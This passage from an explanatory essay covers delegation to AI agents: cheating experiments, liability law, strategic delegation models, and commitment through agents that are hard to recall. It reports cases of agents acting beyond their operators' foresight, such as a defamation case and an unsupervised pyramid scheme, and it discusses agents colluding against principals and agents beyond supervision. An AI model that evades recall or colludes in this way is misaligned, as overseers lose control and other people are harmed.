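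Eight of the 12 groups in which people played for themselves reached the target. Thirteen of 15 groups succeeded when each person picked one of five programs to play for them, and 7 of 8 succeeded when each person configured their own program. Groups of three people and three programs did about as well as groups of people alone, with 11 of 16 succeeding.

These numbers are small. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large between the human groups and the two kinds of delegating group would appear by chance about one time in six. The payoffs also varied more under delegation, so some people gained at the expense of others in their group.

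If the difference from the dice experiments is real, the payoffs may explain much of it. In the dice experiments, lying about a low roll always earns more. In the group game, suppose the other five players each pay 2 units a round, which puts 100 in the pot. A sixth player who pays the missing 20 keeps 20 for certain, while one who pays nothing has a 10% chance of keeping 40, an average of 4. A selfish player would therefore choose a program that contributes, unless they expected the others to make up the shortfall or to fail anyway.

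The instructions also differed. Participants in the group game knew exactly what each program would contribute and when, so they couldn't use a vague goal to distance themselves from what it did. This makes the game similar to the explicit-rules condition of the dice experiment, in which most people stayed honest.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues themselves emphasise a third feature, that delegating participants made a single decision in advance, so they couldn't later give in to temptation or stop paying because they felt betrayed. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by de Melo and colleagues, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them, and just as fairly when they only stated beforehand what they would do in each situation. If the benefit comes from planning ahead, a principal who gives an agent an open-ended goal shouldn't expect it,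 because the agent does the planning.

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list it as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. Their team includes one author from each of the two experiments.

### Whether people delegate for the sake of distance

Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate if they could do so through training data or a dial, but about half delegated regardless of the method offered. After trying both ways, 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including a majority of those who had cheated. The dice experiments therefore support the claim that people cheat more once they delegate, but they don't show that people delegate in order to cheat. Participants had little reason to do that, since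 they could gain at most 25 cents.

Experiments with human go-betweens give more support to the idea that people delegate to avoid blame. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review several in which one person divides money with another. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people who could appoint someone to divide the money for them tended to choose whoever gave away least. When Bartling and Fischbacher let participants punish unfair divisions, the punishment shifted towards the appointed agent and more people delegated. However, the agents also tended to divide the money more fairly, presumably because they would be punished for unfair divisions.

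People can't punish a program in the same way, which removes that pressure towards fairness, although they may still blame it. In the mixed groups that missed their target, 80% of the human players thought that the humans had contributed more, when the programs had contributed very slightly more, though this result comes from only 15 people. If customers and neighbours react similarly, saying that the agent did it should protect a principal's reputation somewhat.

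### Answering for the agent in court

A court may reject that excuse. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes several ways a principal could be liable. Negligent hiring means appointing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling it. Under vicarious liability, a principal is liable for what an agent does within the scope of its job, even if the principal did nothing wrong. Product liability instead falls on those who make or supply a defective product, even if they were careful.

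Lawyers disagree about how well the law of human agents fits software. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying it directly to programs. Gabison and Xian note that other scholars have proposed treating an AI agent's failures as product defects.

The liability rule affects how much reason a user has to check on an agent. Suppose that people who lost money in Krook's pyramid scheme sue the user. In a claim for negligent supervision, the user is at fault for not checking on the agent for weeks. If the user is vicariously liable, ignorance is no defence, and checking earlier could have reduced the damages. If the company that made the agent bears the loss, the user has less reason to check. But vicarious liability generally doesn't cover independent contractors, and courts decide who is a contractor partly by how much control the principal exercised.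 If courts applied that test to AI agents, exercising less control over an agent might help the principal avoid liability.

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup* gives defamatory content as an example of the harms covered, so the section could apply to a case like MJ Rathbun's. But it creates no new duty to supervise, and defendants may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. A principal who never checked what the agent was doing may find it easier to claim that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, although the plaintiff would reply that a careful person would have checked.

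Even without such a law, blaming the software can fail. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was held liable in 2024 for what its customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a fare. But that chatbot only answered questions. A principal whose agent invents its own business plan can better argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Criminal law is more favourable to people who don't look, since many offences require intent or knowledge. Krook concludes that nobody may be guilty in the pyramid-scheme case, because the user and the developer intended no crime, the software cannot legally have intent, and the hired workers may not have understood what they were part of. This holds for the user only while they are ignorant of the scheme; if they discover it and let it run, they are acting knowingly. Krook points out that a "don't ask questions" attitude among the hired workers might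 count as wilful ignorance and so establish a guilty mind. The same reasoning should apply to a user who suspects something and avoids reading the agent's records.

Whether a principal gains by checking that an agent's business is legal depends on enforcement. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the business is illegal. It earns the principal 50 either way, and if it is illegal it costs other people 200. A principal who finds that the business is illegal will close it, so checking costs 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, plus the time it takes. If only principals who knew are liable, not checking costs nothing. If principals must compensate the victims whether or not they knew, not checking costs 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average, multiplied by the chance that the victims identify the principal and win. Ignoring the time, checking is cheaper only if that chance is above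 25%, and it may be far lower for an anonymous operator.

Krook proposes holding users strictly liable (without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge, and making it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Regulators could also require supervision directly, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that many agents fall outside that class, and that the EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They also consider the Act's oversight rules a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people.

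Written records may reduce the principal's legal distance from the act more than any of these rules do. A manager can hint at fraud to an employee in a corridor and leave no trace, but an instruction to an agent is usually text on a computer. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, and Krook cites a 2025 American case in which a court ordered chat logs to be preserved. Records offer less protection when the principal owns the machine and can delete it, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

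## Delegation as a commitment towards rivals

Delegating can save a principal's time or put some distance between the principal and the act. A principal with rivals can also gain by choosing a delegate with a different goal, because this can change what the rivals do, even if the delegate is no better at the task. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 of the "conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". Suppose a government would rather give up a border town than fight for it. If it hands the town's defence to a general who would never give it up, an enemy who knows this may not attack, even if the general has no unusual skill.

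Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent or its goal for the effect on other players. Vickers (1985), Sklivas (1987) and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) applied it to competing firms. In all three models, according to Miller and Pazgal's *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (2001), an owner who cares only about profit first decides how to reward a manager for revenue and cost, and the managers then compete. When a firm has only a few rivals, rewarding the manager for profit alone is almost never the owner's best choice.

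### One principal changes the agent's goal

Suppose Anna and Ben each own a firm, and both firms sell the same good. Each firm decides how many units to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make, so the margin per unit is 60 minus total output.

If Anna makes *a* units and Ben makes *b*, her profit is *a*(60 − *a* − *b*). This is zero when *a* is 0 or 60 − *b*, and it is highest halfway between, so her best response is *a* = 30 − *b*/2. Ben's is *b* = 30 − *a*/2. Both equations hold only when each makes 20 units. The price is then 60, and each earns 20 × 20 = 400.

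For every extra unit that Ben expects Anna to make, he makes half a unit less. If he were certain that she would make *a* units, he would make 30 − *a*/2, and her profit would be *a*(30 − *a*/2), which is highest when *a* = 30. Ben would then make 15 units, and the price would be 55. Each would earn a profit of 15 per unit, giving Anna 30 × 15 = 450 and Ben 15 × 15 = 225.

Anna can't get this result by announcing that she will make 30 units. If Ben believed her and made 15, she would earn more by making 22.5, about 506. Ben can work this out, so he ignores the announcement.

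Suppose Anna leaves the decision to an agent and tells it to act as if each unit cost 25. The agent then calculates its margin per unit as 75 minus total output, so its best response is 37.5 − *b*/2. If Ben makes 15, the agent will choose to make 30. Ben therefore has to expect the larger output, provided he knows the agent's instructions and Anna can't secretly change them. Her profit rises from 400 to 450, even though the agent has no knowledge or skill that she lacks.

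Fershtman and Judd get the same effect through a manager's pay. A manager whose bonus is based 62.5% on profit and 37.5% on sales revenue counts only 62.5% of costs, and so treats a cost of 40 as 25. With an AI agent, the principal could put the false cost of 25 directly in the instructions.

### When both principals do it

Ben has the same opportunity. If Anna states a cost of *s* to her agent and Ben states *t* to his, her agent makes (100 − 2*s* + *t*)/3 units, his makes (100 − 2*t* + *s*)/3, and the price is (100 + *s* + *t*)/3. At her true cost of 40, Anna's profit is

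(100 − 2*s* + *t*)(*s* + *t* − 20)/9.

Her profit is zero when *s* is either (100 + *t*)/2 or 20 − *t*. Her best choice is again halfway between these, at *s* = 35 − *t*/4. If Ben states his true cost of 40, her best choice is 25, as before. If both principals choose their best figure, *s* and *t* are equal, so *s* = 35 − *s*/4 and each states 28. Each agent then makes 24 units, the price is 52, and each principal earns 24 × (52 − 40) = 288.

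The table shows what Anna and Ben earn if each can state either the true cost or 28.

| | Ben states 40 | Ben states 28 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna states 40** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Anna states 28** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because stating 28 is dominant for both, yet both would earn more if neither did it. If they may state any figure, the best one depends on what the other states, but the truth is still a bad choice. Anna should state her true cost of 40 only if Ben told his agent that each unit cost −20.

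Both agents do exactly what their instructions require. The principals lose money because each gave its agent a goal different from the principal's own, and either would lose more by stopping alone. Customers benefit because they can buy 48 units at 52 instead of 40 at 60. Fershtman and Judd also find that if one firm has lower costs, delegation gives it a larger share of the output, which further improves efficiency.

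Governments can use the same strategy. Fershtman and Judd point to work by Brander and Spencer in which a government changes its own firms' incentives to influence a foreign government and its firms. In the example, a subsidy of 15 per unit would lead Anna to treat her cost as 25 even if she ran the firm herself. She would receive 900, of which 450 came from taxpayers, so if all the customers were abroad, her country would be 50 better off than without the subsidy. If Ben's government also subsidised his firm, both countries would be worse off than if neither had paid.

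The incentive to distort the agent's goal depends on having a few rivals who react. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so it would state the true cost. In a crowded market, each firm is too small to affect the others much. By Fershtman and Judd's formula, the stated cost in the example would be 28 with two or three firms, about 34.7 with ten and about 39.4 with a hundred.

### Why a fixed order would end the game

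Ben could protect himself by ordering his agent to make exactly 20 units, whatever Anna does. Anna's agent could then gain nothing by being aggressive, because its best response to a fixed 20 is also 20. If both principals gave this order, each would again earn 400. Fershtman and Judd accept that in a fully predictable market, owners would probably settle on such orders.

They argue that uncertainty makes fixed orders unattractive. An owner who doesn't know next month's demand wants an agent that can respond to it, and an agent that adjusts to the market will usually adjust to its rival as well. Anna can exploit Ben's agent because Ben delegated a goal instead of ordering a particular step. But uncertainty can also limit the distortion. If principals are unsure of their future costs when they write the instructions, they find it harder to pick the right false figure, so they stay closer to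 the truth.

Ritz studies a contract that partly protects against this kind of exploitation by rewarding a manager for market share as well as profit. This makes the manager more aggressive but also less likely to give way to an aggressive rival. In Ritz's model, the contract beats both one that rewards only profit and one that rewards a mix of profit and sales revenue. The firms still face a prisoner's dilemma, but they lose less in it.

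Some firms did pay managers this way. Ritz quotes 2004 filings in which General Motors tied annual bonuses to net income and market share, and Ford included worldwide market share in its bonus formula. Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among the factors that determined executive pay. General Motors' discounts to car buyers averaged $7,032 per vehicle in June 2005, when several car makers were earning little or nothing on their sales.

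These filings show that owners sometimes reward something other than profit, but not why. A board might reward market share because it expects a larger share to bring profits later, or because share is easy to measure. Ritz describes the evidence as suggestive and selective. The evidence would be stronger if boards dropped such bonuses in markets where no rival was likely to react.

### Softer agents when firms compete on price

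Price competition reverses the direction of the distortion. Suppose Anna and Ben sell slightly different products and each sets a price. (With identical products, the cheaper seller would take every customer, pushing the price down to cost.) Each unit still costs 40. The number of units each firm sells is 53, minus its own price, plus half the other's price.

If Ben charges *r*, Anna's profit at price *p* is (*p* − 40)(53 − *p* + *r*/2), which is highest at *p* = 46.5 + *r*/4. Without delegation, each charges 62, sells 22 units and earns 484. When Anna raises her price, Ben raises his by a quarter as much, which sends some customers back to her. She therefore wants an agent that charges more than she would, and she gets one by overstating the cost. In equilibrium, both principals tell their agents that a unit costs 43. Each agent charges 64 and sells 21 units, earning its principal 24 × 21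 = 504.

| | Ben states 40 | Ben states 43 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna states 40** | 484, 484 | 502, 486 |
| **Anna states 43** | 486, 502 | 504, 504 |

Misstating the cost is again the dominant strategy, but now it makes both principals better off. If only Anna does it, Ben gains 18 and she gains 2. The customers lose because they pay more and buy less, even though Anna and Ben have made no agreement. Fershtman and Judd suggest that their theory may fit such markets better, since the owners would welcome the practice.

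The difference between price and quantity competition also depends on which goals a principal can give. In Miller and Pazgal's model, each owner can base a manager's reward on the rival's profit as well as the firm's own. Owners choose managers who put some value on the rival's profit when the firms compete on price, and managers who want the rival to earn less when they compete on quantity. Both kinds of competition then lead to the same prices and profits.

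Applied to the products in the second table, these contracts would bring profits to about 510 under either price or quantity competition. Delegation would therefore still help the principals under price competition, where they would earn 484 without it, and hurt them under quantity competition, where they would earn about 523. Fershtman and Judd didn't allow this kind of contract, partly because paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit could be illegal as an aid to collusion.

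### Contracts that support cooperation

In the original market, where Anna and Ben choose quantities, the most they could earn together is 900, for example by making 15 units each and charging 70. Their agents would choose these quantities if both principals stated a cost of 55. But if Ben stated 55, Anna could state about 21 and earn about 703 instead of 450. Stating false costs is therefore not enough to keep both principals to this arrangement.

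Other contracts could bring Anna and Ben 450 each. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies players who act through agents whose contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. It proves that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Subgame perfection requires the players' plans to remain an equilibrium in every situation that could arise, which rules out empty threats. One of the paper's examples is a market like Anna and Ben's.

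This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma in Fershtman and Judd's paper, where the managers also know each other's contracts. That earlier model allows only contracts that put weights on profit and sales, and avoiding the dilemma depends on a wider choice of contracts.

Renegotiation can also help. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) studies a similar market with two firms, in which owners can see and revise contracts before they become final. The owners can then coordinate on any market equilibrium that gives each at least what they would earn by strategic delegation without renegotiation. For Anna and Ben, that minimum is 288, which each gets if talks fail, and the possible outcomes include the maximum joint profit.

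This benefits the principals, although their customers would pay 70 instead of 60. It also makes the theory less useful. If observable contracts can support so many outcomes, knowing that two firms use agents does little to help predict whether they will compete fiercely or share the market.

### Misreporting to a learning agent

The models from the 1980s concern managers with contracts. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) replaces the managers with software. A typical user is an advertiser who enters a few figures into a website, and an automated agent then bids in a long series of auctions. The agents minimise regret, meaning that over many rounds each does nearly as well as it could have done by always repeating the single best action in hindsight.

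An agent optimises for whatever its user reports, but an honest report may not be the user's best choice. The report changes how the agent behaves, and the other agents learn from that behaviour. The users are therefore playing a game of their own, in which each user's move is what they report to their own agent.

Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, among other classes of games, competition on quantity between two firms with constant unit costs. In their running example, a unit costs half the highest price any customer would pay, and each user's profit is 28% lower in equilibrium than with honest reports. The drop is the same when their model is applied to Anna and Ben's market. Honest reports earn each user 400, a user who alone reports 25 earns 450, and in equilibrium both report 28 and earn 288. Ben's agent doesn't need to know what Anna told hers for this to happen, because it responds to the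 output it observes. Neither agent is trying to influence the other, and the only strategic choice is what the users report.

They show that in this class, misreporting never lowers total output in equilibrium, and that if both firms stay in business, neither earns more than it would with honest reports. But a firm with much lower costs can gain by driving out its rival. Suppose Ben's true cost is 64 instead of 40. With honest reports, Anna makes 28 units and earns 784, while Ben makes 4 and earns 16. If Anna reports a cost of 28, her agent makes 36 units and the price falls to 64. Ben can't make a profit at that price, so he sells nothing, and Anna earns 864.

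Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this class only if one firm would produce nothing anyway or both have zero costs. In other games, the effects of misreporting can cancel out. Kolumbus and Nisan find this in two-player games similar to matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. Users in these games often have a reason to misreport, but in equilibrium they earn exactly what they would have earned if both had reported honestly.

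These results depend on the agents' learning rule and on play continuing long enough for their average behaviour to settle. An agent built on a language model may learn differently, or it may take part in only one negotiation, in which case the rival's agent may not observe enough behaviour to react to.

### Correcting an agent and influencing a rival

A user may also misreport because the agent serves them badly. Dube (*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, preprint, July 2026) studies people who describe themselves to a "proxy", an agent that turns the description into an action. Dube proves that the most a person can gain by misreporting is the difference between the payoff from the best action they could get from the proxy with any report and the payoff from the action they get with an honest one. Honesty is therefore optimal only if an honest report already gets them the best action available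 from the proxy.

A user values an item at 200 and bids through a proxy that always bids the value the user reports. A rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. If the winner pays their own bid, a user who honestly reports 200 gains nothing, because they pay exactly what the item is worth to them. A user who reports 100 wins a third of the time and gains 100 on each win, for an average gain of about 33 per auction. If the winner instead pays the runner-up's bid, the user does best by reporting honestly.

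Dube holds the other proxies fixed when measuring the gain, which leaves out the whole effect on rivals. If Ben's output is fixed at 20, Anna's honest agent already makes the best possible choice, so by this measure she gains nothing by lying. The 50 she gains by reporting 25 comes entirely from Ben's reaction. A user would not need to correct a perfectly loyal agent, but could still want to misreport to influence a rival.

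Dube shows that limiting an agent can give its user a reason to misreport. The user gains by misreporting if the limit moves the agent away from the user's best action but a different report would still lead to that action. Dube had 25 language models from five companies bid for a client, then reduced their bids by keeping only 40% of any amount above 40. A client with a value of 200 should bid 100, and most of the models chose that bid, but the limit reduced it to 64. By claiming a value of about 380, the client could bring the final bid back to 100. The client gained from overstating its value with every model.

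The test provides little evidence about real safeguards. Dube imposed the reduction from outside, and the models did not know about it. Seventeen of them bid half of whatever value the client reported, up to a ceiling, so their result follows almost directly from arithmetic. The result also depends on how the limit is designed. When Dube instead asked five models to choose the best bid from a list of permitted ones, honest reporting was optimal with four of them.

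### Misalignment as a choice

Herrmann and colleagues treat misalignment as a drawback that a principal accepts for the sake of an agent's knowledge or reach, but Anna and Ben introduce it on purpose. If Anna had an agent that always pursued her real interests and ignored the false cost, while Ben's agent still acted on a cost of 28, she would earn 256 instead of 288. She would therefore have good reason to prefer the misaligned agent.

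If nobody could buy an agent that accepts a false goal, Anna and Ben would each earn 400 when competing on quantity, and their customers would pay more. When competing on price, they would each earn 484 instead of 504, and their customers would pay less. Closer alignment between principals and their agents can therefore help or harm either sellers or customers.

This also means that an agent's conduct alone can't show that the agent is faulty. An auditor of Anna's firm would find the agent making 24 units when, with Ben also making 24, Anna would earn more by making 18. The auditor might blame the model's training, but the agent had followed its instructions correctly, and Anna had chosen those instructions because they differed from her own goal.

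## Making an agent hard to recall

In the two-firm example, Anna gained from giving her agent a false cost only because Ben knew the instructions and she couldn't secretly change them. Some principals may therefore have a reason to give up the power to stop their agent or change its instructions.

A bargaining example adapted from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) shows the reasoning, with the players renamed Anna and Ben. Anna offers Ben either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If Ben refuses, neither gets anything. Ben would rather have $1 than nothing, so Anna offers $1. Now suppose an agent decides for Ben and refuses anything below $5. If Anna knows this, she offers $5, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing.

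This works only if Anna learns what the agent will do before she makes her offer. It also fails if Ben can change the instructions afterwards, because once a $1 offer arrives he would want the agent to accept it, and Anna knows that. For the same reason, the agent can't ask Ben to approve each refusal. So Ben seems to do best with an agent he can't supervise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* makes the general point that an agent with irreversible instructions to make a certain move commits the player to that move.

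### What secret instructions can achieve

If Ben can't see what Anna tells her agent in the two-firm market, his output can't depend on it. If he makes 20 units, an agent told that each unit costs 25 would make 27.5, and Anna would earn about 344 instead of 400. She therefore tells her agent the true cost, and both firms earn 400, as they would without agents.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that secret contracts never change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating the agent. When these conditions fail, a secret contract can still work as a commitment, probably because a rival can guess how the agent will behave without reading the contract. Something similar may happen with AI agents. If Ben knows which company's model Anna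 uses, he may know about habits from its training that she can't remove, even if he doesn't know her instructions.

Katz's result also leaves more room for commitment when one player moves before the other. The bargaining game has two Nash equilibria. In one, Anna offers $1 and Ben accepts. In the other, she offers $5 because Ben threatens to refuse $1. Ben himself wouldn't carry out that threat, but an agent with the right instructions would.

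Koçkesen and Ok suppose that Anna can see whether Ben has hired an agent but not what he told it. If hiring costs Ben something but less than $4, he has little reason to pay for an agent that accepts $1, since he could accept $1 himself. So if Ben hires an agent, Anna should conclude that it is tough and offer $5. That is her better choice if she is more than 80% sure the agent is tough. The game also has equilibria in which Ben doesn't hire anyone because Anna would assume the agent was weak. Koçkesen and Ok rule these out by arguing that she has no good reason to assume this.

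That argument is much less convincing for AI agents. They cost little, and people use them to save time, so Anna can infer almost nothing about an agent's instructions from Ben's decision to use one.

In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also find that a principal can benefit from delegation that rivals don't observe, even if the principal could have played the game in person. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the rival is to observe the arrangement. Repetition could help an AI agent that deals with many people, because they could learn from its record how it behaves.

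### What a blurred view does to commitment

Rivals may also see an agent's instructions imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concludes that even slight errors in what a rival observes eliminate the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a small game in which a leader chooses to be firm or soft and a follower then gives way or resists. The leader's payoff is listed first.

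| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is firm** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is soft** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who sees the leader's choice gives way to a firm leader and resists a soft one. The leader therefore chooses to be firm and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose the follower receives a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader is firm will treat any signal of softness as an error and give way regardless. But then the leader can earn 6.40 by being soft, so the follower shouldn't have been certain. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the leader is soft and the follower resists, just as if the leader could not commit.

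van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% errors, one such equilibrium has the leader being firm 99% of the time. The follower always gives way after a firm signal and does so about half the time after a soft one. As the errors become rarer, the result approaches that of perfect observation.

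The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens. Each version of the game had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds with changing partners. In the last round, 19 of the 20 leaders were firm when 1% of signals were wrong, and 14 were firm when 10% were wrong. Only 14 were firm with no errors, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. Noise mattered in the first round, when only 7 leaders were firm with 10% errors, but players learned to be firm with experience. But these were economics students who knew the exact error rate. Someone facing an unfamiliar AI agent for the first time is more like a player in the first round, and doesn't know the error rate.

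A rival may also choose how closely to look. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second player can pay for a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. But some rivals would gain by not looking. If Anna can make her offer and become unreachable before Ben tells her about his agent, the agent's toughness doesn't help him and costs him $1.

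### Instructions that the principal can change

Publishing the instructions isn't enough if the principal can change them later. If Anna could secretly correct the false cost, Ben would ignore it, just as he ignores her announcement that she will make 30 units.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied contracts that principals announce publicly and may then renegotiate in secret. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) summarises their result that such announcements can still commit a principal in some markets. Whether they do depends on whether each side responds to a more aggressive rival by becoming more or less aggressive, and on whether one side's actions help or harm the other. In the 1995 model, the agent learns something relevant after the renegotiation and may quit, so the principal can't replace the contract with a perfect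 one.

Gerratana and Koçkesen's own answer is that the commitment can survive if the principal can't observe the other side's move. In a bargaining game like Anna and Ben's, if the contract covers every outcome and Ben and his agent can both see Anna's offer, they will renegotiate as soon as a low offer arrives, and the commitment fails. Now suppose that Ben can't see the offer. His agent claims that it was low and asks for new terms that would pay it for accepting. Ben refuses, because he can't check the claim and the agent might make the same request after a high offer. The original contract stands, and Anna, expecting this, makes the high offer. In another game, where two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the principal's ignorance doesn't protect the commitment.

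So a principal can sometimes commit just by not watching the agent, but this result assumes that the agent has a claim to be paid. Ben needs a lawyer's agreement to cancel the lawyer's bonus for refusing low offers, but he can rewrite an AI agent's instructions without asking or compensating it. Without further measures, an AI agent is therefore a weaker commitment than a human one.

Supervision weakens a commitment only if the principal would want to intervene when the rival tests it, and could do so in time. If it takes Ben a week to stop his agent and Anna's offer expires tonight, he is committed for tonight. He can read the agent's records afterwards without weakening its position. He could also give the power to stop it to someone who would use it if the agent malfunctioned but who has no interest in saving him $1. Ben only needs to be unable to give in during one negotiation, which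 doesn't require losing control of the agent for good.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software could make a commitment easier to verify, because a rival can read a program but can't look inside a general's head. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models the extreme case, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the others before it decides. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

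Suppose Anna and Ben use such programs to decide whether to check their code before sending it to the volunteer project. If both submit the same program, both check and each gets 3. If Anna submits any other program, Ben's program sends his code unchecked, and she gets at most 2. Neither gains by switching programs, so both cooperate in equilibrium even though they play only once.

Tennenholtz proves that this works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Any combination of the players' strategies, including randomised ones, can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them down to. So many outcomes are possible that the theory predicts little, as with the observable contracts studied by Fershtman and colleagues.

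The identical-text test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs using it would defect against each other if one was written in C++ and the other in Python. A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and defects unless it finds one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that two programs of this kind cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

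Agents built on language models are harder to read. Nobody can prove from a large model's billions of numerical parameters how it will act in a negotiation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) suggests that people's prompts could count as the programs, with the models interpreting them. A prompt is easy to read, but it is a weaker guarantee than a proof. MJ Rathbun's file included the line "Don't stand down", and even the agent's operator claims not to have foreseen what it would do. Readable code doesn't ensure honest strategies either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games, and some of the strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

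Duclaux and colleagues model the more realistic case in which each program has only partial information about the other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. This concerns them because the cooperation they have in mind is collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. If principals make their agents readable so that rivals will believe them, the agents may also find it easier to collude against the principals.

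Software makes instructions easier to show, but also easier to copy and change, so showing Anna a program doesn't bind Ben to it. He could run a different one, or replace it with an update an hour later. Special hardware can help with both problems by certifying which program a machine is running. But even a perfect certificate covers only the agent. Ben could still accept Anna's $1 in person, or through a second agent she has never heard of, unless he has also given up his own right to make the deal.

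Even verification that works doesn't guarantee a good result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people whose agents are arranging a meeting. Each person expects the other's agent to yield to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always insists on their favourite time. The programs can read each other perfectly, but neither can give way, so the meeting doesn't take place.

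### Automatic retaliation and Perimeter

The best-known argument for making a decision irrevocable comes from nuclear deterrence. Once an attack has destroyed a country, firing back saves nobody, so an attacker may doubt that the survivors would do it. Schelling's reasoning about commitment suggests making retaliation automatic and telling the enemy. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if its computer detected an attack. He thought it might deter very well, but rejected it because nobody could control it.

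The Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, came closest to this in practice. It used command rockets that would fly over the country after an attack and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the deployed system required a human decision to launch. The leaders first had to activate it in a crisis. If officers in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leaders, and sensors detected nuclear explosions, the officers could launch the command rockets.

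Hoffman drew on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter. Other witnesses disagree about the officers' role. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the system would launch the missiles automatically once activated. No public document settles the question, but in both accounts the leaders turn the system on first.

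Perimeter is poor evidence that states give up control to strengthen a threat. The Soviet government kept it secret, and the American public learned of it in 1993, when the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*. A system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yarynich gave a different reason for building it. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could activate Perimeter and wait instead of having to fire within minutes, knowing that retaliation would still be possible. If he was right, the system was meant to give the leaders more time to change their minds.

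### Agents that nobody is supposed to own

Some people want an agent that can't be recalled for reasons unrelated to rivals. An owner may want it to continue a project after their death, or to keep a service running if a government orders them to close it. Others see an agent without an owner as an artwork or a political ideal. In 2016 the Berlin art project terra0 proposed that a program could sell licences to cut a forest's timber and use the income to buy the forest from its human owners, so that the forest would own itself. These motives don't depend on anyone else verifying the agent's instructions, so they aren't limited by the problems of observability.

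Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where digital money came from, is the clearest case of software that its makers can't recall, though it is not an AI agent. Its developers gave up the ability to change the core programs in 2020. The United States imposed sanctions on them in 2022, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that programs nobody can control are not property the government could block under the law it had used. The government lifted the sanctions in 2025. In August of that year, a jury still convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

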